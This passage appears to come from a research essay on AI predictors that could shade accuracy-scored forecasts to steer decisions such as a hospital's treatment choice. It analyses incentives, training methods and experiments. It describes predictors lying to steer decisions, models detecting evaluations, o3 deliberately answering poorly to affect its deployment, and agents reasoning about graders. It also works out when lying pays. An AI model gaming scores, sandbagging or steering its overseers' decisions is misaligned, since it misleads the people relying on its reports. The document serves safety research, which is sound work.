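The second request doesn't mention a decision, but it asks about two alternative treatments for the same person. A medical record usually gives one treatment and one result for each patient, so the question strongly suggests that someone is choosing between the two.

None of these requests mentions a score or how closely the hospital follows the forecasts. A human predictor could read about both in a contract, but an AI system would have to learn about them from its instructions or infer them from its training.

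### How sure the predictor has to be

A predictor that is unsure about its role can still weigh the possible gain from a false forecast against the possible loss. Suppose two treatments work 50% and 25% of the time. The predictor assigns probability r to the max rule being applied, and probability 1 − r to the case coming from a record where the treatment was picked at random and its forecasts can't change anything. It could report just under 25% for the better treatment and the true 25% for the worse one.

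If the max rule applies, the lie raises its expected score by 0.125. If the case is from the record, there is an even chance that the patient had the better treatment, for which the false forecast loses 2(0.25)² = 0.125. The expected loss is therefore 0.0625. The lie pays if

0.125r > 0.0625(1 − r),

that is, if r is more than one third. Under the logarithmic rule, the threshold is about 35%.

A predictor can lower this threshold by splitting the lie between both forecasts. Because the penalty is quadratic, two small errors lower its score less than one large error would. If r is 0.25, the best lie that reverses the ranking is to report about 34% for each treatment, with the worse one very slightly ahead. Splitting the lie benefits the predictor whenever r exceeds about 24%.

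The threshold also depends on the treatments.

| Better treatment works | Worse treatment works | Gain if the max rule applies | Loss if the choice was random | Simple lie pays above | Best lie pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.385 | 0.303 | 44% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.125 | 0.063 | 33% | 24% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.016 | 0.656 | 98% | 98% |
| 30% | 29% | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

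When the treatments are almost equally good, a predictor needs to assign only a small probability to its forecasts affecting the decision for lying to improve its expected score, but the patients lose little. Doubt about whether its forecasts matter protects patients best in the third case, where lying would gain the predictor little and lose 81 recoveries per hundred patients. It protects them less in the first case, where lying would lose 55 per hundred.

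Paying the predictor more per point of score doesn't change the threshold, because the gain and the loss from lying grow in proportion. Higher pay does lower the threshold if lying has some fixed disadvantage. Suppose that, in the example with 50% and 25%, the predictor dislikes lying as much as losing 0.05 points at the original rate. The simple lie then benefits the predictor only if r is above 60%. If the hospital pays ten times as much per point and the dislike stays the same, the threshold drops to 36%.

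Adding treatments can raise or lower the threshold. With one treatment that works half the time and nine that work a quarter of the time, the predictor has to lie about only one of the ten, and the threshold falls to 1 in 11 (about 9%). With those numbers reversed, it has to lie about nine, and the threshold rises to 47%. The threshold is also 47% with two treatments if the doctors in the old records chose the better one 90% of the time, because the false forecast is then more likely to be scored against an outcome.

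### Withholding information

These thresholds suggest a remedy. The hospital could keep the predictor ignorant of its role, or at least unsure about it, and still follow every forecast.

In principle, the hospital can completely remove the predictor's incentive to steer its choice by hiding its preferences. If the predictor thinks the hospital is equally likely to want blood pressure to rise or to fall, it expects each drug to have an even chance of being chosen, however it ranks them. It therefore does best to report honestly on both. Choosing a drug at random would create the same incentive, but some patients would then get the worse drug.

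People can't easily hide from a predictor which outcome they want, because it needs to know what an outcome is to forecast it, and the description of most outcomes shows whether people want them. Relabelling recovery as "outcome A" helps only until the predictor recognizes from the data what the label stands for. Past decisions also reveal preferences. If the hospital always follows the forecasts, a predictor that learns which drug a single earlier patient received can work out which outcome the hospital wanted.

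A predictor that doesn't know one of a decision maker's preferences can instead exploit a preference that everybody shares. It may not know whether the hospital wants the patient's blood pressure to fall, but it knows that the hospital wants the patient to live. If the forecast covers deaths, the predictor can falsely report a small chance that the first drug will cause a fatal reaction. If the hospital wanted the pressure to fall, the lie leads it to reject the first drug. If it didn't, it would have chosen the second drug anyway, and the lie doesn't lower the predictor's score. The predictor therefore no longer needs to be two-thirds sure of the hospital's preference about blood pressure.

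Secrecy would also rule out some useful questions. Hudson shows that a decision maker can search a long list of actions with a single comparison. They first ask a predictor which action they will choose, then compare that action with all the others as a group. The predictor can answer the first question accurately only if it understands the decision maker's preferences.

The hospital could instead hide which decisions are live. It could mix each live case with nine old ones whose outcomes it already knows, and score all ten the same way. If the predictor can't tell them apart, r is 10%, and in the example with 50% and 25% neither lie improves its expected score. But the live cases have to be very hard to tell from the old ones. A clue that is four and a half times as common in live cases as in old ones is enough to raise r from 10% to one third. A patient's age, a drug approved last year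 or a mention of next Tuesday could be such a clue, and removing these details could make the forecasts less accurate.

### What language models know about their situation

Language models, the AI systems that learn by predicting text, are the predictors most likely to work out their role without help. Researchers have mostly studied a related skill, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

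*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best within its family. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models with up to 2 billion parameters were close to guessing, and that the best open model it tested reached 0.714, against 0.819 for people in earlier work. Training a model to follow instructions improved detection by 0.05 to 0.17, while letting it reason at length made no reliable difference.

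Suppose a predictor could recognize live decisions as well as these models recognize tests, and that one query in ten was live. Suppose also that the signal it used to tell live cases from old ones followed bell curves of equal width for the two groups. At an AUROC of 0.89, 57% of the queries that looked at least as live as a typical live one really would be live. That is well above the one-third threshold, so the disguise would fail for many patients. At an AUROC of 0.76, only 26% of such queries would be live, which is below the threshold.

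However, Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the results as an upper bound on what a model would notice by itself. Some of the clues also have little to do with purpose. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, because every judging model rated transcripts by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use.

Tests and real use also don't correspond neatly to old cases and live decisions. Several questions in *EvalDetectBench* ask whether someone will act on the answer or only score it, but a predictor gains from shading its forecasts only if someone both acts on them and scores them. In one transcript that comes close to this situation, the model was asked for a spreadsheet of profits and losses and told that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the note about grading as proof of a test.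 GPT-5.4 concluded that the task was real, since real work gets reviewed too. A hospital that grades its predictor would want it to be honest under either reading, but only a predictor that reasoned like GPT-5.4 would see an opportunity to improve its score by steering decisions.

Models can also reason about their evaluation without being prompted. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya trace a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported on in September 2025. Over part of the run, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although no training task was about alignment. On tests of ability, this share stayed at zero. Metagaming, the paper's term for broader reasoning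 about graders, rewards and monitoring, increased on both kinds of test.

One of their experiments resembles the hospital's problem. The model learned that it was taking a test, and that a score above a certain threshold would stop its developers from deploying it. In a second version, a score below the threshold would block deployment. Reasoning about being tested increased substantially over training only in the first version, where the model could gain by doing badly. Between the end of that training phase and the released model, the rate of deliberately poor answers rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The model was therefore sometimes willing to give false answers to change a decision that depended on them. But the instructions had stated the decision rule, and the model's stake was its own deployment rather than its accuracy.

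Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding assistant and about 0.03% of sampled model turns from ChatGPT. The model did not show awareness of its deployment setting in any of the confirmed cases. These figures count only reasoning that models write down. In one test where a model could falsify a log, written metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples by release, and OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down.

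A predictor might also learn how its developers score it without finding the rule in any document. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on facts that revealed little individually. In one task, each training example gave the distance between a known city and a place called "City 50337". The place's real name was never given, but afterwards the model could identify it as Paris and name a typical food there. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say how biased the coin was. The learning was unreliable, especially for complicated patterns and for GPT-3.5, which did worse than GPT-4 on every task given to both.

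A predictor trained on thousands of scored decisions would see evidence in each one of a comparatively simple pattern, that the treatment it rates higher is the one whose forecast counts. However, none of the five tasks concerned the model's own training, so the study shows only that models can combine scattered evidence. Work by Betley and colleagues, summarized in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), comes a little closer. They found that models can accurately describe habits they picked up in additional training, but a model that can do this still may not know which reward produced the habit.

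Some signs of training don't depend on the text. Developers sometimes use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and isn't used afterwards. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) applied dropout to one of two sentences in a prompt and asked eight open models which sentence had been disturbed. Every model reached at least about 80% accuracy at some dropout strength, and most reached 100%. A model with this ability might recognize training even if its developers carefully disguised the queries. However, the experiments disturbed only single sentences, and many recent models are trained without dropout.

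Fornasiere and colleagues also cite developers' own reports that recent models know about their graders. Anthropic found signs of this in most of the long coding tasks at the start of one phase of training. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a security test in July 2026, they were reasoning about how to satisfy the test's grader. A doctor's question doesn't mention a grader, but current models evidently can know about one. Coding tasks with a grader are still very different from the predictor's problem, in which the score depends on what someone else does after reading the forecast. A predictor would have to recognize that the doctor's choice affects its score.

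Bengio and colleagues design the training to remove the motive to steer, so they don't rely on the predictor being ignorant of its role. Their predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, including how people will act on them, just as it forecasts the effects of anything else. Hudson describes a case where knowledge could still matter. Developers might train a model only on historical data and then use it where it knows it can influence the outcome. On the historical data, a model that reports what it believes and a model that reports whatever will score best would give the same forecasts. They would differ only once the second model realized that its forecast could affect a real decision.

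## Could ordinary training produce a predictor that steers decisions?

A predictor may fully understand that its predictions affect decisions and still not try to exploit this. Whether an AI model acts on the incentive that accuracy scores create depends on how it is trained. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Some methods of choosing those steps push the model towards steering decisions, while others that use the same score do not.

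### Two ways to raise a score

When the hospital gives treatment a with probability R(P, a), the predictor's expected score is

Σ R(P, a) S(P(a), Q(a)).

A small adjustment to the model can raise this sum by making a forecast more accurate or by changing how many patients get each treatment. The product rule of calculus separates the two effects. If ∇ stands for the rate of change as the parameters change, then

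∇ Σ R(P, a) S(P(a), Q(a)) = Σ R(P, a) ∇S(P(a), Q(a)) + Σ S(P(a), Q(a)) ∇R(P, a).

The first sum on the right, the forecasting part, holds the choice of treatment fixed and moves each forecast towards the truth, with more weight on treatments the hospital gives more often. The second sum, the steering part, holds accuracy fixed and moves patients towards the treatment with the higher expected score.

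Suppose the hospital uses the softmax rule with k = 2, surgery works 60% of the time, and the predictor honestly forecasts 5% for the drug. The table gives the slope of the expected score with respect to the forecast for surgery. A positive slope pushes the forecast up and a negative one down.

| Forecast for surgery | Forecasting part | Steering part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.284 | −0.166 | 0.118 |
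| 55% | 0.146 | −0.153 | −0.007 |
| 60% | 0 | −0.144 | −0.144 |

A model that follows only the forecasting part settles at the true figure of 60%. One that follows both parts settles just below 55%.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, draw this distinction for a single forecast that influences its own outcome. A stop-gradient tells machine-learning software to treat a quantity as a constant during an update. If the developer applies one to the forecast's influence on the world, the slope of the expected score no longer includes G′(p)f′(p), the term that pulls the best-scoring forecast away from the truth. The remaining term, G″(p)(f(p) − p), is zero at a fixed point. The split above extends their idea to a choice among several actions, which their post doesn't cover.

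### Which training methods reward steering

The incentive to steer affects a model only if its forecasts influence the outcomes that the developer scores and the training method gives a forecast credit for that influence.

Training on old patient files does not meet the first condition. Doctors chose those treatments years ago, so the model's reports cannot change R, and ∇R is zero. Treutlein and Hudson make the same point about historical data in general, noting that learning to influence outcomes brings no advantage when the outcomes have already happened. The choice of training method therefore makes no difference, even if the method would reward influence where it was possible.

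Suppose the hospital deploys the predictor, and after each patient the developer adjusts it so that its forecast for the treatment given would have scored better against the outcome. If a patient has surgery and recovers, the update raises the forecast for surgery, regardless of whether the patient should have had the drug instead. Averaged over patients, these updates equal the forecasting part alone. For a single forecast, Treutlein and Hudson show that such updates have the same average as gradient steps with a stop-gradient, which converge to a nearby fixed point under suitable conditions. Retraining the model from scratch on data produced by its previous version also leads to a fixed point, as long as the outcome responds less than one for one to the forecast.

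Repeated retraining differs from steering, as the earlier event whose chance moves by 0.4 points for every point of the forecast shows. A developer who starts at the best-scoring forecast, 80%, sees the event happen 68% of the time and retrains the predictor to forecast 68%. The next two forecasts are 63.2% and 61.3%, approaching the fixed point of 60%. The average quadratic score falls from 0.536 towards 0.52 as the forecasts change. A method that rewarded steering would have stayed at 80%.

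In reinforcement learning, a model tries outputs and becomes more likely to produce ones like those that earned high rewards. If the reward is the live score, both conditions hold. Treutlein and Hudson give two versions. Policy gradients raise the probability of reports that scored well, whatever the reason. Q-learning estimates the average score of every possible report and picks the highest. Under either method, a report of 4% for surgery and 5% for the drug would earn an average of 0.905, while an honest report would earn 0.52.

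Training can reinforce a lie only after the model has tried it. Suppose the model's reports vary around the truth, with independent errors of about 10 points in each forecast. It would rank the drug above surgery in only about 1 report in 20,000, so training might never reinforce the higher-scoring lie. If the treatments instead worked 50% and 25% of the time, the model would reverse their ranking in about 1 report in 26. Under the max rule, those reversed reports would score about 0.57 on average, against 0.48 for the others, so reinforcement learning would have plenty of higher-scoring false reports to reinforce.

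Steering can also enter when developers choose between finished models, since they often train several times with different settings and keep the settings that produced the best results. Treutlein and Hudson warn that selecting models by the score they accumulated while their forecasts were influencing events favors models that steer, even if every step inside each run has a stop-gradient. In the example with the 60% event, a setting that happened to leave the forecast at 80% would score better than one that reached 60%. The selection pressure in that example is weak, because the developer would need about 5,500 forecasts under each setting before the score gap of 0.016 reached two standard errors. In the example with surgery and the drug, the gap is 0.385, so about six patients would be enough.

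Hudson adds economic competition to the list. Competition can favor predictors that steer patients to a worse treatment even if no company shades its forecasts or thinks about scoring. Suppose twenty companies sell predictors, and each predictor has its own fixed errors, with a standard deviation of 15 points, in its forecasts for two treatments that work 50% and 25% of the time. About 12% of such predictors rank the worse treatment first. Each predictor serves a similar hospital that follows the max rule, and after many patients a health authority recommends the one with the highest average accuracy score. A predictor that ranks the treatments correctly can't average more than 0.5, but one that ranks them wrongly does so whenever its forecast for the worse treatment is within 25 points of the truth. In at least 84% of such contests, the hospital using the winning predictor gives patients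 the worse treatment.

| Method | Do forecasts influence the scored outcomes? | Does a forecast get credit for its influence? | Does training reward steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, on a fixed record of past cases | No | There is none to credit | No |
| Updates on realised live scores, or retraining on live data | Yes | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning on live scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
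| Choosing models, settings or suppliers by live accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of these verdicts come from Treutlein and Hudson and apply to a single forecast. The two conditions, the entry for reinforcement learning on old cases, and the contest between suppliers are inferences from their results and from Hudson's separate work.

Whether training a learner to reduce its regret (the score it has missed) encourages steering depends on how regret is measured. Suppose the newspaper with the bank-run forecast announces 60%, and a run then has a 60% chance. Given that chance, no other forecast has a higher expected score, so the newspaper has no regret by Treutlein and Hudson's measure. They contrast this with work by Jagadeesan and colleagues, which also counts the outcomes that other forecasts would have caused. By that measure the newspaper's regret is 0.37, because announcing that a run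 was certain would have made one very likely and scored 0.89. Training the newspaper's model to reduce the second kind of regret would train it to cause bank runs.

### Forecasts that stay too low

Retraining on live data never rewards steering, but it also doesn't correct a false forecast that keeps a good action from being chosen, as Treutlein pointed out about gradient descent. So the errors that survive retraining can look like shading.

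Suppose the drug works 50% of the time and surgery 60%. If the predictor overestimates surgery at 70%, the hospital operates and retraining brings the forecast down. If it underestimates surgery at 40%, every patient gets the drug, and the forecast stays at 40% because there are no surgery outcomes to correct it. Retraining therefore corrects errors that make an action look too good, but not those that make it look too bad.

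This can happen often. Suppose doctors have used the drug for years and know its success rate, but surgery is new and its first forecast comes from five patients. There is a 32% chance that at most two of the five recover. The forecast is then 40% or lower, the hospital gives up surgery for good, and 10 fewer patients in every hundred recover. With 20 early patients, the chance that the first forecast for surgery is below 50% is still 13%.

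Uncorrected pessimism also affects unpredictable actions more than predictable ones. Suppose a farmer's usual wheat yields 50 units, and two new kinds both average 52, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 2. The farmer tries each new kind on four fields, uses the average yield as the forecast, and plants that kind only if its forecast beats 50. The farmer rejects the variable kind 34% of the time and the steady kind 2% of the time. Over many such choices, the farmer drifts towards predictable crops, even though no part of the process is designed to steer.

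An observer who sees only that good but uncertain actions keep getting low forecasts therefore can't conclude that the predictor is gaming its score. A pessimistic predictor believes its 40% forecast and would also give it for an old case on which nothing depends, whereas a shading predictor would forecast 60% for the old case and 4% for the live one. The pattern of errors also helps distinguish them. Under the quadratic rule, shading the forecast for an action that works 90% of the time can't raise the predictor's expected score if the alternative works 80% of the time, but a run of bad luck with the first few patients can make a predictor underrate that action as easily as any other.

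The remedies also differ. Results from another hospital's operations would correct the pessimistic predictor, and a model that generalises well might correct the error using data on similar patients. More data about surgery can't correct a predictor that already has accurate information about surgery but outputs a different prediction.

### What past data leave undecided

Hudson lists four pathways by which a predictor could come to steer even if nobody deliberately trains it to:

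1. The model searches over possible forecasts and chooses between them by expected score, because developers built it that way or because it learned to.
2. Selection pressures other than gradient descent act on it. Besides economic competition, Hudson names population-based training, in which developers train many models side by side and carry the best ones forward.
3. A model trained only on historical data generalises to live decisions by taking its influence on them into account.
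4. Developers create powerful models by some process that doesn't rely on gradients.

Selection pressure and gradient-free development can bring a reward for steering back into training. Search and generalisation are more troubling because they could lead a model to steer even if its training never rewarded steering.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* explains why training on past data doesn't determine whether a model will take the influence of its own forecasts into account. Those forecasts never influenced anything in the historical record, so training doesn't reward the model for considering their influence. But the record also contains no case in which one of them should have had an effect and didn't, so training doesn't reward ignoring that influence either. The record also contains many people reasoning about how others will react to their predictions, and the model may have learned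 to reason the same way.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a companion to the post on stop-gradients, Rubi and Johannes describe what the model might have learned instead. It could predict the world as it will actually unfold, including the effects of its answer, or as it would unfold if it gave no answer. It could also predict a world in which some AI system answers, without recognising that it is that system. All of these fit the historical data equally well. Rubi and Johannes call a predictor consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world when choosing what to predict. They think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that would make it more likely. They are more hopeful about a weaker property, that the predictor tries to get each forecast right without regard to later ones. They think this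 is plausibly the default.

Their pessimism is about consequence-blindness, which is a demanding standard. A predictor could fail to meet it just by correctly forecasting that the hospital will follow its advice, and that forecast does no harm. To steer decisions, the predictor must also choose one report over another because of its effects.

### Searching for the best answer

A predictor might steer decisions after ordinary training if it produced its forecasts by search. Suppose a model drafts several reports, estimates the score of each and gives the one with the highest estimate. On old patient files, this gives the same answers as honest reporting. But when the model faces a live decision and knows how the hospital chooses, it estimates a score of 0.905 for "surgery 4%, drug 5%" and selects that report. The search then steers the decision, even though training never rewarded steering.

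Whether a predictor that searches for the best-scoring report steers decisions depends on what the search holds fixed. Treutlein and Hudson consider a predictor with two components. One picks the report that scores best under the current beliefs, without accounting for how the report will change them. The other then updates the beliefs in light of the report. The two can settle only at a fixed point, where the report matches the updated beliefs, so the predictor still ends up reporting what it believes will happen.

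When there are several possible actions, this design still has the problem of uncorrected pessimism. If the belief component predicts that the hospital will give the drug, no forecast for surgery changes the expected score. A report of 4% for surgery and 5% for the drug can therefore persist, since the forecast for the drug is accurate and the belief that the hospital will choose it is correct. The honest report is equally stable. Which one the predictor reaches depends on where it starts, and nothing in the design favours the predictable treatment. Treutlein and Hudson count this lack of preference as a safety advantage, but add that a system that searches for fixed points could still reach a bad one.

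*Conditioning Predictive Models* is more pessimistic. It argues that a model that solves for a self-consistent prediction has an incentive to choose one that is stable and likely, because that gives the best single forecast. Its example is a model trained on old share prices and news. Someone asks the model for the price of a stock a year from now and trades on the answer. A forecast that the price will fall can cause the fall even if everyone would prefer a rise, because each person who hears the forecast is better off selling.

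This worry applies only if the model aims for a high score on its forecast. The paper calls it plausible that models will generally try to maximise accuracy, and argues that this would be dangerous, but does not assume that it will happen.

### Accuracy as a learned goal

The same paper lists what a capable language model might have become after training on prediction. It leaves out designs such as a loose collection of rules of thumb, on the grounds that they would probably fall behind as models improve. The remaining possibilities include a model that forecasts what some data source will show, an agent that tries to minimise its training loss, an agent that tries to maximise its accuracy over the long run, and an agent that has an unrelated goal and predicts well only to get through training.

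These three predictors would behave differently in the hospital. The plain forecaster reports 60% and 5%. The agent that pursues long-run accuracy would shade its forecasts, and it might also give a poor forecast now to make later questions easier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the agent that minimises its training loss as assuming it is being trained and forecasting what the training data would contain. If that data came entirely from old files, the agent would treat a live patient as one more file and gain nothing by lying about surgery, but it would have a reason to shade its forecasts if its training had included live decisions.

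Some researchers think prediction is the easiest goal to instil safely because it is simple. Almost all the difficulty of predicting text lies in knowing about the world, and any capable model needs that knowledge. Once a model has it, the instruction to minimise the loss should be "almost trivial to encode". An elaborate hidden goal would be no simpler, so training is less likely to produce one.

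This argument addresses hidden goals but doesn't help against shading. If minimising the loss is trivial to encode, then a predictor that pursues its score is about as simple as one that just forecasts, and both fit past data perfectly. A preference for simple models can't favour either unless one is slightly simpler, and nobody knows which.

### Does a predictor recognise itself?

Before it can steer on purpose, a predictor has to recognize that the forecaster it knows about in the world is the process now producing its answer. In an early exchange on the AI Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, people disagreed about how naturally this would happen. The exchange followed *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story by the researcher Abram Demski about a prediction machine. An engineer in the story remarks that "The answer to a question isn't really separate from the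 expected observation."

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its world model might include a machine called Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but it would treat that machine like any other object and learn about it by observation, as a neuroscientist learns about brains. It would need extra code, an "ego", to give that machine special status. It also couldn't condition on its own answer, because it wouldn't know the answer until it had finished working it out.

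Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, disagreed. He argued that machine learning favours simple models, and that a model that needs to know about itself is simpler if it uses one copy of the same information both in the machinery that makes predictions and in its picture of the world. That shared copy is the ego. John_Maxwell answered that most training data contain nothing about the model, so there may be no second copy to remove. Demski thought that the model might have good guesses about what it was about to predict, even if it couldn't be certain.

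Today's language models are trained on a lot of text about language models, so the premise of Hubinger's argument is easier to accept than it was in 2019. But the argument establishes only self-recognition. A predictor can represent both that the hospital will read the forecast and that the forecast is its own, and still report 60% for surgery.

Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, thought the answer depended on whether the model's forecasts affect its training data. If they do, he expected training to favour a model that reasons correctly about its own influence and finds fixed points, because its forecasts come true. If developers train the model only on data it can't affect and then freeze it, he agreed that it probably wouldn't behave this way.

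Demski contributed a mechanism that needs no self-recognition. If a person tends to do whatever the machine predicts, the first predictions make the person's behaviour slightly more regular. The machine learns this more regular pattern, especially the predictions that work well as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. The person's life becomes more predictable even though neither the person nor the machine is trying to make it so. If the machine starts to anticipate this process, it may immediately predict the behaviour that the process would have produced eventually.

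Demski's pair follows only the forecasting part of the gradient, and what it converges to depends on how people respond. The newspaper that keeps correcting its figure from 65% ends up near a 90% chance of a bank run, which is easier to predict than a 65% chance. Retraining moves the 60% event towards a less predictable outcome. This kind of feedback can therefore make the world more or less predictable, whereas steering for a score can only move towards higher scores.

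### Why the score need not become a goal

John_Maxwell summarised the main sceptical point as "Selection, not control." Gradient descent searches for parameters that give a low loss on the training data. Developers use the loss to choose between models, and a model that does well on it need not represent the loss internally or have the goal of reducing it. If a new way to lower the loss becomes available after training, the model may not use it, because its parameters encode a way of answering questions that never included that option.

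A predictor trained only on past cases has also had no practice at steering. To shade its forecast, it must report 4% for a treatment that it estimates works 60% of the time. In every file where the patient had surgery, such a report would have worsened its score by 0.627 on average. Training has pushed it towards reporting its actual estimates millions of times, and has never included a case where doing otherwise improved its score.

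Training also acts against a tendency to shade forecasts if the tendency shows up during training. Suppose a model mistakes 1 old file in 100 for a live decision and shades its answer, and half of the patients in the files had surgery. Its average score falls by about 0.003, the same loss as from a constant error of four percentage points in all its forecasts. Training routinely removes errors of that size. The model could keep the tendency without lowering its score only if it never shaded its answers on old files. Training on realistic files therefore leaves only models that are very good at telling old files from live decisions, or that never had the tendency.

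Practice matters less for systems that reason. A person who has only ever played chess honestly can still see how to cheat. Similarly, a model that has learned to work out which answer will score best, and to give it, needs only to recognise that its answer can affect the outcome of a live decision to start steering. The sceptical case is therefore strong for a network that maps a patient's details straight to a probability, but weaker for a model that reasons at length about what its graders will reward, as some models have done during reinforcement learning.

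### Training that mixes both kinds of signal

Developers of current language models usually combine methods from different rows of the table. They first train a model to predict a fixed body of text, a stage with no steering part, and then use reinforcement learning, often with rewards based on what human raters prefer. Bengio and colleagues (July 2026) see a danger in each stage. A model that learns to imitate what people write may also imitate human drives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards outputs for their effects on the people who judge them, which they describe as selection pressure towards outputs that steer the world. Their design therefore trains the predictor only on a fixed dataset.

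The bias towards predictable outcomes requires reinforcement learning that rewards a forecast for its accuracy on events the forecast helped to bring about. Imitating people and pleasing raters create somewhat different dangers. A model that imitates people might slant a forecast because human advisers sometimes do, for instance to talk a patient out of risky surgery. A model that learned to please its raters would lean towards forecasts they like to hear. Both models could give dishonest forecasts without favouring predictable outcomes, because neither was rewarded for accuracy.

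Some researchers want a model to account for its own influence. Treutlein and Hudson cite methods, such as one by Izzo and colleagues from 2021, that estimate the complete gradient to find the performatively optimal model. A hospital that used these methods with an accuracy score would deliberately include the part of the gradient that rewards steering.

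## What have experiments on trained predictors found?

Hudson ran the simulation that comes closest so far to the hospital's problem. Each predictor sees eight numbers that describe a situation and forecasts the chances of eight outcomes for each of eight actions. A randomly generated neural network sets the true chances. The decision maker has randomly generated preferences and follows a softmax rule, so even a tiny change in a forecast slightly shifts the probability of each action. Hudson trained the predictors on the logarithmic score and deliberately let the gradient pass through the decision maker's choice, so that it included the steering part.

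### What the simulated predictors learned

Hudson measured accuracy in two ways, once with each action weighted by its chance of being taken and once with all eight actions weighted equally. Predictors trained on the plain score improved most on the weighted measure. On the equal measure, they improved at first and then got sharply worse, and at about that point the decision maker's utility stopped rising. Predictors trained with zero-sum scoring kept improving on both measures, and the decision maker's utility kept rising too. Error bars on Hudson's graphs show that the differences are statistically significant, but the paper's text doesn't give their size.

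The simulation's conditions were fairly favorable to accuracy scoring. Hudson notes that actions with high utility tended to have more extreme outcome distributions. An action that spreads its probability over eight outcomes has a middling expected utility, while the best of eight actions usually concentrates its probability on an outcome the decision maker likes. The better actions were therefore often the more predictable ones. Plain accuracy training still led to worse decisions, and it would probably do more harm in a hospital where the best treatment has an uncertain outcome.

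Hudson used zero-sum scoring in two ways. In the exact version, the predictor competes against a frozen copy of itself, P′, which makes the same forecasts. The gradient of its expected score is then

Σ R(P, a) ∇S(P(a), Q(a)) + Σ [S(P(a), Q(a)) − S(P′(a), Q(a))] ∇R(P, a).

The two copies agree, so the difference in square brackets is zero, leaving only the forecasting part. In the other version, dropout makes one model produce two slightly different tables, which compete against each other. Both versions gave very similar results.

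The versions differed more when Hudson tried to remove steering from predictors that had already learned it. The exact version worked about as well as stopping the gradient from passing through the decision, as expected from the formula. The dropout version removed steering faster and more completely, and led to higher utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over stopping the gradient but not over the exact version.

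An action that the predictor badly underrates is rarely taken, so the forecasting part is slow to correct the forecast for it. Hudson speculates that small disagreements between the two tables help with this. Suppose surgery works 60% of the time, and the two tables forecast 20% and 10%. Under the quadratic rule, the predictor that forecasts 20% outscores the other by 0.18 on average whenever a patient has surgery. It therefore gains if surgery becomes more likely, and it can make surgery more likely by raising its forecast.

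The pattern held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, switched to the quadratic score, used more than two predictors or first trained the predictors on historical data. The last result suggests that initial training in honest forecasting did not stop the predictors from steering once later training rewarded it.

These experiments show that zero-sum scoring can work in training as well as in theory, at least for small networks. They provide little evidence about whether steering would arise unprompted, because Hudson let the training gradient pass through the decision, and no developer can compute a gradient through a real doctor's judgment. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, an online account of the project, Hudson treats the theory as the main result because it concerns predictors that are more goal-directed than current models.

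### Selection can reveal a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether steering can appear when the gradient doesn't reward it, using learners whose behaviour changes the data they see later. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and revealed if the training method can teach the learner that behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

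In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, and is scored by squared error. The best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero for both gives an average total error of 2 per round. Always predicting zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second gives about 1.25, because it adds 0.25 to the error on the second number and removes the error of 1 on the first.

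Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed this test. Each update reduces the error on the current round, so the learner is not rewarded for making the next round easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which copies of the best 20% of learners regularly replaced the worst 20%. A learner that happened to predict a high second number had an easier task and a lower error, so the method copied it. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, although the score and the gradient updates had not changed.

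In another test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns it 0.5 more on the current round than cooperating, but lowers its next reward by 1. Always cooperating averages 0, and always defecting averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to value only the current reward, which should make them defect. Learners without population-based training almost always defected, but those with it often cooperated, particularly when the population was large and selection was frequent.

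Q-learning could fail the same test without any selection between learners, and in 10 of 30 runs it ended up cooperating most of the time. A learner that tends to repeat its moves mostly receives 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting, so cooperating can look as good as defecting. The learner ended up cooperating only from a particular starting point, and from others it always came to defect.

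Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. If one learner sacrifices accuracy to make its environment easier, another learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the first. In both tests, context swapping reduced unwanted behaviour to close to the level seen without population-based training, though with ten learners and selection on every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

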